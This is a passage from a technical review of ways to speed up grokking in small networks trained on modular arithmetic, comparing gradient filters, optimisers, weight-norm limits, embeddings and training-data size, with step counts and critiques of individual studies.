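| a + b mod 97 | 1,650 | 1,780 | 1,820 | 900 |
| a − b mod 97 | 4,330 | 2,990 | 1,340 | 1,467 |
| a · b mod 97 | 1,280 | 1,150 | 1,400 | 918 |
| a² − b mod 97 | 4,820 | 3,830 | 2,730 | 1,845 |
| ac + bd − e mod 7 | – | 8,853 | – | 1,896 |

The third row is the task on which Lee and colleagues reported their 50-fold speed-up. Ordinary training now took 1,280 steps instead of 39,890. The moving-average filter made it 1.1 times faster, and the exponential filter made it slightly slower. Lee and colleagues' best Grokfast run took 790 steps, which is only 1.6 times faster than this baseline. The comparison is rough because the step counts come from two implementations, but it suggests that most of the original speed-up came from a slow baseline.

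The filter still helped on other tasks, so its benefit seems to depend heavily on the task. The exponential version made subtraction 3.2 times faster, and the moving average produced a solution on the five-number task, where ordinary training produced none.

*Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay*, a single-author preprint, also found a small benefit. It tested Grokfast's exponential filter (β = 0.98, K = 2) on a one-layer transformer learning addition modulo 97 from 30% of the pairs. All five seeds generalised. The median run took 0.77 times as long as ordinary training with the same seed, a speed-up of 1.3, and the ratios ranged from 0.43 to 0.85. Another ten runs combined the filter with the extra loss term that groups related examples, and none of them generalised within the budget.

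Several differences could explain why the filter gave a 1.3-fold speed-up here and a more than tenfold speed-up in the original experiment. The most important is probably the baseline, which here used AdamW with a weight decay of 1. Delayed generalisation is reliable at that setting, so there was less room for improvement. The filter also amplifies only the gradient, not the weight decay. If weight decay causes most of the change during the plateau, a stronger gradient should make little difference.

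The batch sizes also differed. Lee and colleagues used batches of 512, so their gradients fluctuated with the random choice of examples. The replication used the whole training set at every step, which removes this source of fast variation. The gradient then probably consists mostly of slow components, and AdamW cancels much of the effect of amplifying them all at once. If so, the filter should help more with small batches. Changing only the batch size would test this.

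Finally, the filter settings may not have suited the new task. They came from a search on multiplication with small batches, where speed depended on both β and K. Zhou and colleagues also found the moving-average version sensitive to its settings. The replication used only one setting, so a better-tuned filter might have given more than a 1.3-fold speed-up, though a fair test would have to tune the baseline just as carefully.

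### Learning how to change the gradient

NeuralGrok replaces the fixed filter with a small network, called the amplifier, that learns how to change the gradient during training. The amplifier takes the gradient g and returns a positive weight for each of its entries, with the weights adding up to 1. If p stands for these weights, the main network then trains on

g′ = c · (p·g) / ‖p·g‖

where p·g multiplies each entry of the gradient by its weight. The division fixes the length of the gradient at c, usually 1. Because the weights are positive, the amplifier can strengthen or weaken an entry but can't reverse its sign.

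To train the amplifier, Zhou and colleagues set aside 2% of the training examples. After every four ordinary steps on the two-number tasks, they copy the main network and update the copy once with the amplified gradient. They then measure the copy's loss on the reserved examples and adjust the amplifier to reduce it. This trains the amplifier to produce updates that help on examples outside the current batch, without using the test data.

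NeuralGrok was 1.4 to 3 times faster than ordinary training on the four tasks that both methods learned. On subtraction, Grokfast's exponential filter was slightly faster than NeuralGrok. The speedups are measured in training steps of the main network and exclude the work of training NeuralGrok's amplifier, so NeuralGrok's savings in computing time must be smaller.

It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from what the amplifier learns. In a separate test, Zhou and colleagues kept ordinary training but rescaled every gradient to length 1. This alone let the network learn the five-number task, which it had not learned in a million steps of ordinary training, and removed most of the instability on the other tasks. Without rescaling, held-out accuracy kept swinging between nearly 100% and below 5% after the network first generalised. Grokfast's exponential version showed similar swings,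 while its moving-average version and NeuralGrok were stable. Comparing methods by when accuracy first reaches 95% therefore makes the unstable ones look better than they are.

### When rounding errors stop learning

Part of the problem with ordinary training may be rounding. To calculate the loss, a network turns its scores into probabilities with a function called softmax, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. If m is the margin by which the correct answer's score exceeds the combined scores of the others, the correct answer gets a probability of

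1 / (1 + e^(−m))

This probability is always slightly below 1. But a computer working in single precision, the usual format for these experiments, loses numbers below about 6 × 10⁻⁸ when it adds them to 1. Once m passes about 16.6, the computer stores the probability as exactly 1. The loss for that example becomes zero, and so does the part of the gradient that would raise the correct answer's score.

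In the peer-reviewed paper *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) call this softmax collapse and argue that it often prevents generalisation without weight decay. They trained a network with two hidden layers on addition modulo 113. With enough training data, the network began to generalise without weight decay but stopped improving when softmax collapse set in. It improved further in double precision, where rounding starts at a larger margin. When it trained on only 40% of the pairs, softmax collapse set in before any progress on held-out data, and double precision did not help.

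This could explain why Power and colleagues saw generalisation without weight decay while Nanda and colleagues, who used less data, did not. With less data, the network fits its training examples more easily, and its margins reach the rounding limit sooner.

To test whether collapse was the cause, Prieto and colleagues took a network that was in the process of generalising and removed the correct answers' contribution to the gradient at epoch 6,000. Generalisation stopped, much as it does when collapse happens by itself. They also tried preventing collapse with StableMax, which replaces e^x in softmax with

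s(x) = x + 1 for x ≥ 0, and s(x) = 1/(1 − x) for x < 0

StableMax replaces softmax's exponential with a function that grows far more slowly. If two answers score 20 and −20, softmax makes the first about 2 × 10¹⁷ times as likely as the second, but StableMax makes it only 441 times as likely, so rounding doesn't erase the difference. With StableMax and no weight decay, networks generalised on three tasks, including addition with 40% of the pairs, where ordinary softmax had left them at chance. Their weight norm rose substantially as they generalised. They still generalised only after a delay, and because the softmax networks did not generalise, there is no baseline time from which to calculate a speed-up.

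Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, fix the rounding error without replacing softmax. Standard code calculates the gradient for the correct answer's score as

1/(1 + e^(−m)) − 1

which rounds to zero at large margins. The same quantity can be written as

−e^(−m) / (1 + e^(−m))

and in this form it remains accurate up to a margin of about 88 in single precision.

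They compared the fix with earlier remedies on addition modulo 31, using a one-layer transformer, a weight decay of 1 and three to five seeds. With AdamW's ε (a small constant added to the number it divides by) at its default of 10⁻⁸, mean held-out accuracy after 10,000 epochs was 100% with the fix, 97.3% with StableMax and 94.3% with standard code. The results for StableMax and standard code varied by about five percentage points between seeds, so this is weak evidence that StableMax beats standard code. The test is also slightly unfair to StableMax, which Prieto and colleagues designed for training without weight decay. Calculating the loss in double precision also reached 100%, so changing the number format works as well as the fix at these settings.

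The fixed loss generalised sooner than standard code on all five seeds. Barron and colleagues attribute this to a cycle of sudden loss spikes, known as slingshots, in the standard code. When nearly all examples have passed the rounding limit, the gradients almost vanish, and so does AdamW's running average of their squares. Eventually some examples fall back below the limit and their gradients return. AdamW divides these by the tiny average and takes a huge step, which damages the solution. Barron and colleagues also predict when spikes will occur from the margin, which levels off at about ln(1/ε) with weight decay. At the default ε this is 18.4, just above the rounding limit of 16.6. Raising ε to 10⁻⁷ lowers it to 16.1, and standard code settles without spikes.

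Spikes can do more damage without weight decay. On a² + b² modulo 97, with a much smaller ε, one spike cut the standard network's held-out accuracy from 61% to 23%, while the network with the fixed loss went on to reach 85%. Similar spikes may have contributed to the instability that Zhou and colleagues saw in ordinary training, although they didn't test for rounding errors. Rescaling every gradient to the same length would keep AdamW's running average from vanishing, which might be why rescaling helped in their experiments.

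### Removing growth that only adds confidence

Softmax collapse requires very large margins, which Prieto and colleagues attribute to growth of the weights. After memorisation, this growth still lowers the loss by making the network more confident in the same answers. They found that updates after memorisation pointed largely in the direction of the existing weights, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.9 in the output layer (1 would mean the same direction).

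On this account, growth in the size of the weights causes the delay because it takes up most of each update. It also explains why weight decay helps only after a while. Early in training, larger weights reduce the loss by more than they add to the penalty, so the weights keep growing. Once the two effects balance, later updates can change the direction of the weights.

If growth is the problem, removing it should remove the delay. Prieto and colleagues do this with a method called ⊥Grad, which subtracts the part of the gradient that points along the weights:

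g⊥ = g − (θ·g / θ·θ) θ

Here θ·g is the dot product of the weights and the gradient. For example, if θ = (3, 4) and g = (2, 1), then θ·g = 10 and θ·θ = 25. The method subtracts 0.4 × (3, 4) from g and leaves (0.8, −0.6), which is at right angles to the weights. A small enough step against this remainder still lowers the loss.

With ⊥Grad and no weight decay, a transformer learning subtraction modulo 113 reached 100% held-out accuracy within 400 steps, and training and held-out accuracy rose almost together. Ordinary training without weight decay showed no improvement on held-out data. Because that baseline fails, the comparison with tuned weight decay is more informative. On modular addition, increasing weight decay shortened the delay until, at a value of 8, the network no longer generalised fully. ⊥Grad was faster than the best of these settings and had nothing extra to tune. This is better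 evidence than exists for most methods of speeding up grokking, but it covers only one network and one task, and Prieto and colleagues show the curves without stating the size of the speed-up.

The gains mostly disappear in ordinary machine learning. On the CIFAR-100 image dataset, ⊥Grad raised accuracy from 60.0% to 62.7% over five seeds. It made no clear difference on the easier CIFAR-10, and it was slightly worse than standard training on the larger ImageNet and on Wikipedia text. StableMax did considerably worse on both ImageNet and the Wikipedia text, where its top-five accuracy (how often the right word was among its five best guesses) fell from 60.5% to 51.9%. Networks in such training rarely become confident enough for softmax collapse, so preventing it helps little.

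### Moving equally fast in every direction

Another way to change the step is to even out its size across directions. The gradient for a matrix of weights is also a matrix, which can be broken down into directions, each with a strength called its singular value. Gradient descent moves quickly along the strong directions and slowly along the weak ones. Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob (2025), in *Egalitarian Gradient Descent*, argue that this difference in speed can cause delayed generalisation. Their method rescales the gradient so that learning proceeds at the same speed in all these directions. They report that networks trained this way generalise much faster, and that the plateau sometimes disappears completely.

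Equalising the speeds of learning in different directions can only help where the gradient is weak but not zero. In the ridge regression model of Xu and colleagues, the initial weights that cause the late errors lie in directions with no gradient, so equalising the speeds would not change them.

Muon, an optimiser already used to train language models, applies a similar idea. It keeps a running total of past gradients for each weight matrix, as momentum does, and orthogonalises that total by replacing all its singular values with values close to 1. Calculating the singular values exactly would be slow, so Muon approximates the result by repeating a short series of matrix multiplications, normally five times.

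Tveit, Remseth and Skogvold (2025), in *Muon Optimizer Accelerates Grokking*, compared Muon with AdamW on modular arithmetic, greatest common divisors and the parity of ten-digit binary numbers, each with three versions of softmax. The mean time to reach 95% held-out accuracy was 153.09 epochs with AdamW and 102.89 with Muon, which is about 1.5 times faster.

That average combines very different tasks and softmax versions, and Tveit and colleagues don't say how many runs each condition had. They also used up to 80% of the pairs for training, which tends to make the delay short. The reported p-value of 6.3 × 10⁻⁸ is smaller than any t-test could give with their t-statistic of 5.02. The correct value would still be tiny, but the error is a reason to replicate the result.

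*The Active Ingredient in Muon's Grokking* (Wang, 2026), a single-author preprint, tests which part of the Muon optimiser matters for the delay. Muon orthogonalises each update and scales it according to the shape of the weight matrix, and Wang switched these two parts on and off separately. The main experiment trained a one-layer transformer on 40% of the pairs in addition modulo 97, with five seeds. The table shows the mean number of steps until held-out accuracy first reached 95% and until it stayed at or above that level for the rest of the run.

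| Optimiser | First reaches 95% | Stays at 95% or above |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 2,372 | 4,488 |
| Muon | 1,856 | 1,856 |
| Muon, orthogonalisation only | 1,744 | 1,744 |
| Muon, scaling only | 3,088 | 4,932 |
| Muon, one repetition instead of five | 1,544 | 3,136 |

Orthogonalisation accounts for all of Muon's improvement over AdamW, since scaling alone did no better than AdamW. Muon first reached 95% accuracy 1.3 times faster than AdamW, but reached it for good 2.4 times faster, because AdamW's accuracy kept dropping again. With one repetition of the orthogonalisation step instead of five, Muon reached 95% sooner but took longer to settle. In a further test with eight seeds, six of the runs with one repetition and no scaling collapsed after generalising, with accuracy falling as low as 23% in some.

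The second measure also has a weakness, because a longer run has more time to collapse. In a separate set of runs with four seeds and the same learning rate, Muon took 4,744 steps to settle instead of 1,856, even though it first reached 95% at the same average step. Wang doesn't discuss the difference, but longer runs might explain it. If so, sustained times are only comparable between runs of equal length.

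Muon wasn't faster on every task. On subtraction, it took 8,925 steps to first reach 95% and one of five seeds failed, while AdamW took 5,850 steps and always succeeded. Wang attributes this to the scaling and states that the versions without it beat AdamW here. The version with one repetition did, at 5,040 steps, but the version with five took 6,230, more than AdamW.

Changing the learning rate mattered more than changing the optimiser. When Wang raised AdamW's learning rate from 0.001 to 0.003, the time to first reach 95% fell from 2,381 steps to 838, a 2.8-fold speed-up. Muon took 881 steps at that rate, so it was no longer faster than AdamW to reach 95%. Both optimisers then needed thousands more steps to settle, but Muon settled sooner, at 6,631 steps against AdamW's 7,769.

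## Can the initial weights, the weight norm or the architecture remove the delay?

Gradient filters and new optimisers change the training steps. Researchers have also changed the network itself, by altering the size of its weights, how it represents its inputs or what its layers can pass on. On modular addition, some of these changes remove the plateau, so that training and held-out accuracy rise together.

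### Smaller weights

In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2023) tested how the weight norm affects generalisation by training networks with the norm fixed at many different values. They rescaled the weights to the chosen norm after every step and recorded the final training and test loss. Plotted against the norm, the training loss is L-shaped. It is high when the weights are too small to fit the data and close to zero at all larger norms. The test loss is U-shaped because networks with very large weights fit the training data but do badly on new examples.

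The delay occurs when a network starts on the right-hand side of the plot, where the two curves differ. The network fits its training data first and generalises only after weight decay has reduced its norm to the value at the bottom of the U. A network that starts with a norm at or below that value can reach a solution that generalises without this delay.

If this is right, larger initial weights should create a delay on tasks that normally have none. A network learning the handwritten digits of MNIST shows no delay with standard initial weights. Liu and colleagues trained one on 1,000 of the 60,000 images, after multiplying its initial weights by a constant (nine in one set of runs). The network fitted its training images quickly but improved on the test images much later. The small training set also mattered, because with more images the test loss stays low over a wider range of norms.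 They produced a weaker delay with film reviews. With initial weights six times the usual size, a network fitted 1,000 reviews within about 100 steps but began to improve on other reviews only around step 1,000.

In a toy problem, one network was trained to imitate another from 100 examples. It generalised quickly when its initial weights were half the usual size, with or without weight decay. With initial weights twice the usual size and no weight decay, it did not generalise within 100,000 steps.

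Modular arithmetic shows a delay even with standard initial weights. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the way the network represents the numbers. While the representations are still random, the later layers have to learn roughly p² separate cases, where p is the modulus, and this takes large weights. Once the representations are orderly, about p cases remain and much smaller weights are enough. In a one-layer transformer learning addition modulo 113, the weight norm rose during memorisation, then fell below its initial value as the network generalised. When they started this network at 0.8 times its usual norm and held it there, training and test accuracy rose almost together. They show this for a single setting and don't report the size of the speed-up.

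Keeping the weight norm low during training seems to matter more than starting with a low norm. In *Let Me Grok for You*, Xu, Ni and colleagues (2025) carefully tuned the initial scale of a feed-forward network on the same task, but the delay remained. This fits the clamp experiments of Truong and colleagues, in which the effect of a single rescaling soon wore off.

In the single-author preprint *What Makes a Representational Prior Work?*, Howe (2026) measured how much fixing the norm can shorten the delay. The network, a one-layer transformer without LayerNorm, learned addition modulo 97 from 30% of the pairs and took about 20,000 epochs to generalise under ordinary training. Howe then held the norm at values from 35 to 70, with three seeds for each. At the lowest values the network generalised within hundreds of epochs. Above about 45, every additional 10 units made generalisation at least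 31 times slower. If a norm of 45 is taken as ρ = 1, this slowdown corresponds to a ≈ 15.5 in the exponential clamp law, close to the value of about 15 that Truong and colleagues found for their attention model without LayerNorm.

The right norm is hard to choose in practice. Howe chose 45, which is near the level where ordinary runs settled after generalising, so finding it required finishing a slow run first. Howe writes that plain training collapses on either side of the best norm, but the sweep shows this only for norms that are too high. A low guess therefore looks safer than a high one, though the lowest norm that Truong and colleagues tried was too low at modulus 31.

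### Better representations of the inputs

An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a symbol inside a network. It normally starts random, and the network has to learn a useful arrangement, such as the circles in the rotation circuit, during training. Xu, Ni and colleagues tested the effect of supplying the arrangement in advance. They trained a feed-forward network on 25% of the pairs in addition modulo 113 and encoded the numbers in four ways.

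The delay was obvious with one-hot encoding, which treats every number as an unrelated symbol, and with general-purpose embeddings from an OpenAI text model. With binary digits, held-out accuracy improved steadily. The circular encoding represents each number a by the cosines and sines of 2πka/p for a few chosen frequencies k. With it, the network fitted its training data and generalised perfectly at the same time. This encoding is the first stage of the rotation circuit, so the network only had to learn the rest. Binary digits removed the abrupt jump for addition but not for multiplication, so an encoding that suits one task may not suit another.

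The same experiment weakens the idea that the delay is always a late move from lazy to rich training. Xu, Ni and colleagues measured how much the network's linear approximation changed during training. It changed in a similar way with all four encodings, but only two of them produced a clear delay.

For most tasks nobody knows a good encoding in advance. Their method, GrokTransfer, gets one from a smaller network. They train the small network on the same data until it starts to generalise, and copy its embedding table A into the large network. The large network's embedding is then

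E = A · B

where B is a random matrix that converts the small network's lists of numbers to the length the large one needs. Training continues as usual and adjusts both A and B.

Xu, Ni and colleagues prove that this removes the delay in a simple classification problem. In their experiments, each example had 80,000 coordinates. The label was the product of the first two, which were each 1 or −1, and the rest were small random noise. A wide network trained normally on 400 examples fitted them by epoch 5 and began to generalise around epoch 80. A network with three hidden units can't get more than 75% right, because the four combinations of signs require four units, but it still learns which coordinates matter. A wide network that uses the small network's weights as its embedding classifies the training data perfectly, and new data almost perfectly, after one step of gradient descent. The proof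 assumes that the small network has learned three of the four combinations, as it did in the experiments.

On modular addition, copying the embedding of a small feed-forward network into an eight-layer transformer made training 5.3 times faster in wall-clock time, including the time spent training the small network. The embedding was copied as soon as the small network reached 30% test accuracy. Training took 2.8 seconds for the small network and 71 seconds for the transformer, compared with 393 seconds for the same transformer from scratch. In a two-layer transformer, the delay between 95% training accuracy and 95% test accuracy was 46 epochs with the copied embedding and 1,119 with Grokfast. These figures don't include any measure of variation between seeds.

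The small network still goes through the delay. When Xu, Ni and colleagues took its embedding at various points between epochs 100 and 2,000, the large network generalised well only with embeddings taken after the small network's jump in generalisation. GrokTransfer therefore moves most of the delay to a network in which each epoch takes very little compute.

Minegishi, Iwasawa and Matsuo retrained a sparse subnetwork from its initial weights, which has a similar effect but takes much more computation. According to Xu, Ni and colleagues, this almost closes the gap between memorisation and generalisation. But finding the important connections requires first training the full network from the same initial weights until it generalises, so the method saves no training overall.

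### Signals of fixed length

Yildirim (2026), in *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking*, a single-author preprint, limited the signals inside the network instead of its weights. In a transformer, each position in the input carries a list of numbers, the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. Yildirim's spherical version divides this list h by its length after every addition,

h ← h / ‖h‖

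so only its direction can carry information. The output weights for each candidate answer also have length 1, and an answer's score is 10 times the cosine of the angle between its weights and h.

No score can then exceed 10. If the correct one of 113 answers scores 10 and all the others score 0, its probability is 99.5%. The network therefore can't become so confident that rounding errors stop it from learning. LayerNorm doesn't guarantee this limit, because it usually includes adjustable scales that let the signals grow again.

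Yildirim trained on 30% of the pairs in addition modulo 113, with ten seeds per setting. At a learning rate of 0.0001, networks with LayerNorm took 54,160 epochs on average to generalise, and spherical networks without weight decay took 2,480, a 22-fold speed-up. At a learning rate of 0.0006, the averages were 7,800 and 820, a 9.5-fold speed-up. As with Grokfast, the 22-fold figure partly reflects a slow baseline. The speed-up on multiplication was about 13-fold. In the spherical networks, training and test accuracy rose together from the beginning. These networks also used the usual circuit, as they kept over 99% of their accuracy when reduced to their five strongest frequencies.

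Attention normally sets how much each position takes from the others. In a separate test, Yildirim fixed it so that every position took one third from each of the three input symbols. The idea is that a + b doesn't depend on the order of a and b, so the network shouldn't have to treat the two positions differently. All ten LayerNorm networks reached 100% test accuracy with no visible plateau.

Neither change helped with combining permutations of five objects, a task in which order matters and networks don't use circles. Standard networks generalised in eight of ten runs, after about 40,000 epochs. Spherical networks fitted the training data but never generalised in 20 runs of 100,000 epochs each. Yildirim concludes that the sphere helps because it suits circular solutions. Standard networks with fixed attention reached about 99% accuracy, but no sooner than usual. A network that ignored order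 could answer only about half of these examples correctly, so fixed attention evidently preserves some information about order.

Tiwari, Chauhan and Singh (2026), in *Radial Suppression Accelerates Algorithmic Generalization*, use a gentler version of the same constraint. For a hidden layer with d signals h, they add a penalty to the loss that is proportional to

(‖h‖ − √d)² / d

The target length √d keeps the typical size of each signal near 1. With the penalty, a network with two hidden layers trained on half of the pairs for addition modulo 97 passed 90% test accuracy after an average of 2,460 epochs over five seeds. With a weight decay of 0.1 and no penalty, it took 15,540 epochs, or 6.3 times as long. The speed-up was 1.5 for a small transformer. For a ten-million-parameter transformer learning three-digit addition, it was 2.3 in steps and about 2.1 in wall-clock time, over three seeds.

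The sixfold figure is doubtful. Elsewhere the preprint gives 6,167 epochs for what seems to be the same setting, which would reduce the speed-up to 2.5. The baseline is also weak, because Tiwari and colleagues report weight decays of only 0.001 and 0.1, while many other studies use 1. If the delay is inversely proportional to weight decay, ordinary training with a weight decay of 1 could generalise sooner than training with the penalty. Tiwari and colleagues also acknowledge that the penalty changes several properties of the network at once, so their evidence that signal growth causes the delay is correlational.

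### Which part of the sphere does the work?

Yildirim's fastest configuration combined five changes: fixed-length signals, fixed-length output weights, scores multiplied by 10, no weight decay and circular initial values in part of the embedding. Hampton, Khan and Khan (2026) separated these changes in *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking*, a preprint covering 960 runs. In 160 of the runs, they left out the circular initial values and tried every combination of the other four changes on addition modulo 113, with ten seeds for each. The table gives the mean number of epochs to pass 95% held-out accuracy for the runs that did so within 50,000 epochs. Where fewer than ten runs succeeded, the number that did is in brackets.

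| Output weights | Score multiplier | Weight decay | Free signals | Fixed-length signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 1 | 0 | none | none |
| Free | 10 | 0 | none | none |
| Fixed length | 1 | 0 | none | 911 (9) |
| Fixed length | 10 | 0 | none | 1,240 |
| Free | 1 | 1 | 44,100 (2) | 4,500 |
| Free | 10 | 1 | 21,900 | 2,760 |
| Fixed length | 1 | 1 | 24,680 | 660 |
| Fixed length | 10 | 1 | 9,420 | 820 |

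Without weight decay, networks generalised only when both the signals and the output weights had a fixed length. Only this combination limits the scores. If either length can grow, the network can keep becoming more confident in its training answers. With weight decay, fixing the length of the signals made generalisation 8 to 37 times faster across four comparisons, although one of them relies on only two successful baseline runs.

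Hampton and colleagues caution that this design can't separate the effect of the sphere from that of smaller scores. In another set of runs, they kept both lengths fixed, left weight decay on and changed only the multiplier. Networks generalised after 580 to 820 epochs with multipliers from 1 to 10, after 2,000 with a multiplier of 20 and after about 7,400 with 100. The signals lay on the same sphere in every run, so the ninefold slowdown between multipliers of 10 and 100 must come from the size of the scores. This supports the idea that the weight norm also acts through the scores.

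The circular initial values made little difference. They reduced the mean time to generalise from 1,240 to 720 epochs in spherical networks without weight decay, but ordinary networks without weight decay never generalised even with them. Fixed attention helped more. All ten ordinary networks with fixed attention generalised, after 4,880 epochs on average, compared with two of ten with learned attention.

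The complete spherical configuration failed on some closely related tasks. It succeeded in all ten runs on multiplication modulo 113 and on addition modulo 97, but in only one of ten on subtraction modulo 113 and in none on addition modulo 59. Yildirim's explanation doesn't cover these failures, because both tasks have circular solutions. On addition modulo 59, the networks never exceeded about 30% held-out accuracy. They may have memorised the training pairs and learned only that a + b equals b + a, which would give about that accuracy because the mirror image of a held-out pair has a 30% chance of being in the training set.

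None of the spherical networks with 10, 11, 12 or 16 layers generalised within 50,000 epochs, although ordinary deep networks did. With two layers, the spherical networks generalised about 11 times faster in 25 runs over five data splits, at 1,608 epochs against 18,368. But by epoch 50,000, five of the 25 spherical runs had fallen back below 95% accuracy on held-out data, compared with two of the 25 ordinary runs. All five still had perfect training accuracy.

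### Telling the network which examples belong together

Limits on weights and signals contain no information about what the network should learn. In the companion preprint *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay*, Howe supplied such information directly, through the extra loss term that pulls related examples together. The experimenter divides the training examples into groups. For two examples i and j from the same group, the term includes

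−log [ e^(10 z_i·z_j) / Σ_k e^(10 z_i·z_k) ]

Here z is the network's internal representation of an example, reduced to 64 numbers and scaled to length 1, and k runs over all training examples except i. The term is small when each example is much more similar to its own group than to the rest.

Howe kept the form of this term and changed only the groups. The runs used the network and task from the clamp sweep, with a limit of 50,000 epochs. The table combines results from both preprints. The speed-ups are medians of comparisons with ordinary runs from the same seeds, and a value below 1 means the runs were slower.

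| Groups in the extra term | Runs that generalised | Median speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| No extra term | 10 of 10 | 1 |
| Same a + b mod 97 | 22 of 30 | 0.8 to 1.25, depending on strength |
| Same a − b mod 97 | 14 of 15 | 0.8 |
| Mirror pairs (a, b) and (b, a) | 15 of 15 | 2.7 |
| Similar size of a and of b | 1 of 15 | – |
| Random | 0 of 20 | – |
| No extra term, norm copied from a + b runs | 0 of 15 | – |

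The random groups had the same sizes as the a + b groups. Their failure shows that not every term of this form allows generalisation. It does not show whether random groups fail because they are wrong for the task or because no rule describes them, so that the network can only memorise them.

When the groups followed a − b, which is a consistent rule but the wrong one for addition, 14 of 15 runs still generalised, so groups don't have to match the correct answers. Howe's explanation is that a − b and a + b require the same cosines and sines of a and b, and differ only in how the network combines them.

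Grouping examples by the size of a and b tests that explanation. Examples share a group when their values of a fall in the same band of ten and their values of b do too, for instance a from 20 to 29 and b from 50 to 59. A network can learn this rule, but periodic features can't easily express it. Only one of 15 runs generalised, so it isn't enough for the groups to follow a learnable rule. The preprint that introduced the a − b groups had predicted this result.

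The failure of the runs with the copied norm rules out another explanation, that the grouped runs succeeded because grouping raised the weight norm.

The controls are much better evidence that the wrong groups block generalisation than that the right groups speed it up. Grouping by a + b failed in eight of 30 runs and ordinary training failed in none of ten, but this difference could be due to chance. At the two lower strengths, the median run was slower than ordinary training. At the highest strength, six of ten runs were faster than the ordinary run with the same seed, and two never finished.

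Mirror pairs worked better, although only 31% of the training examples had a partner in the training set. Using them requires knowing that order doesn't matter in addition, but not knowing the correct answers. Howe suggests that the term does less harm when it applies to fewer examples, and the norm did grow less in these runs.

Applying the term briefly also worked better than applying it throughout. When Howe grouped by a + b for only the first 2,000 epochs, all ten runs generalised, with a median speed-up of 2.7. Grouping for 2,000 epochs from epoch 2,000 gave a median speed-up of 2.1. A short period also saves training time, since the term makes each epoch about 1.5 times slower.

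Howe attributed the stalled runs to the growing norm and tested this by holding the norm at 45. All ten runs then generalised, with a median speed-up of 8.6 and a maximum of 22. Howe calls this clamp "standalone", meaning only that it needs no ordinary run from which to copy the norm; the loss still included the grouping by a + b.

Howe's later preprint includes the missing comparison. Ordinary training at the best clamp value was as fast as training with the groups, so the speed comes from the clamp. The groups make training less sensitive to a badly chosen norm. An extra 10 units slowed the grouped runs by a factor of only 1.22, but slowed ordinary training by a factor of at least 31. Combining the clamp with mirror pairs gave a median speed-up of 17 times, but over only five seeds.

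These results come from one author and mostly from one modulus and data fraction. On multiplication modulo 97, random groups again blocked generalisation in all five runs, and the clamp with the correct groups was 9.8 times faster than ordinary training.

### Does memorisation have to come first?

Networks with a circular encoding, a low fixed norm or spherical signals can generalise without a visible plateau, so memorising the whole training set first isn't necessary. Such results are weaker evidence about ordinary training when the network is given part of the solution, as it is with a circular encoding, groups based on the correct sum or a sparse subnetwork taken from a finished run. A network with this help can skip the search that an ordinary one has to make. GrokTransfer uses no outside knowledge of the task, but its small network goes through the search instead.

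The low fixed norm is better evidence, because it builds in nothing about addition. The sphere specifies no modulus or frequencies, but it is a less clear case because Yildirim chose it partly to suit circular solutions. Even so, spherical networks with random initial embeddings learned the rotation circuit without first fitting all the training pairs.

Training and held-out accuracy curves that rise together show that memorisation never got far ahead of generalisation, but they can't rule out some memorisation in such networks. A network that is right on 60% of both training and held-out pairs may still have stored some of the training pairs individually.

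There is little evidence that memorising first is an advantage. *A Simple Method for Accelerating Grokking*, a forum post, describes a penalty on the squared weight norm that begins only when training accuracy reaches 99%. With tuned settings for both methods, it beat Grokfast on modular addition and subtraction and tied on multiplication, though accuracy was unstable afterwards. The post doesn't test the same penalty applied from the first step, so the benefit may come entirely from the penalty rather than from its delayed start.

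In some tasks the general rule is easier to learn than the individual examples. Song and Ye's fitted laws imply that this is true for small networks on modular division, which should generalise before they memorise. Howe found no delay on small parity problems or on artificial grammars in which verbs had to agree with their subjects. On the grammars, median held-out accuracy peaked at 90% by epoch 500 and then fell to 73% as training continued. With no delay to shorten, the extra grouping term raised the final accuracy only to 76%.

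## How do the amount and the kind of training data change the delay?

Changing the training data can shorten or remove the plateau without changing the network or the optimiser. Power and colleagues measured the effect of the amount of data in most detail on the composition of permutations of five objects. There are 120 permutations, so the full table has 14,400 pairs and each percentage point is 144 examples. When the training set was between about 25% and 30% of the table, each percentage point removed increased the median time to 99% held-out accuracy, over seven seeds, by 40% to 50%. These increases compound, so going from 30% to 25% would make generalisation take five to eight times as long.

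Memorisation time stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps and generally fell as the data shrank, so the plateau accounted for all the extra training. Within this range, using less data delayed generalisation, but the networks still eventually reached 100% accuracy. Power and colleagues saw a similar pattern on every task their networks learned, and when they trained on much larger fractions of the data, the training and held-out curves rose almost together.

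The smallest workable fraction depends on the task and the training method. Operations in which order doesn't matter, such as x + y, tended to need less data than related ones in which it does. Weight decay more than halved the data needed, compared with most of the other changes tested. These results measure the data needed to generalise within 100,000 steps, so a network trained on less may still generalise with longer training. However, two theories propose a threshold below which a network won't generalise however long it trains.

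### Enough examples to fix the embedding

Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022) argue in *Towards Understanding Grokking* that a network generalises once its training examples allow only one arrangement of its embeddings. Their toy network learns ordinary, non-modular addition. It looks up an embedding for each of the two numbers, adds the embeddings, and passes the sum to a decoder, which produces the answer.

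Suppose the training set contains two sums with the same answer, i + j = m + n. If the decoder gives a different answer for every different input, the network can get both right only if

E_i + E_j = E_m + E_n

where E_i is the embedding of i. Each such coincidence in the training set adds an equation. With enough equations, the embeddings have to lie at equal distances along a straight line. Then E_5 + E_9 equals E_6 + E_8 even if 5 + 9 was never in the training set, and a decoder that has learned 6 + 8 also answers 5 + 9 correctly.

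The numbers 0 to 9 give 55 different sums, counting a + b and b + a as one. The equations don't determine the line's starting point or spacing, so it takes eight independent equations to put the ten embeddings on an evenly spaced line. A random 40% of the sums, or 22 examples, provides about eight independent equations on average. Liu and colleagues calculated that the probability of a random training set providing enough equations rises sharply when it contains around 40% of the sums. Their trained networks showed a threshold at about the same fraction.

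The theory also predicts how long generalisation takes. It replaces the real loss with the average squared error in these equations. Gradient descent then removes each independent error in the embeddings at its own exponential rate, and the slowest rate μ sets the time:

generalisation time ∝ 1 / (ημ)

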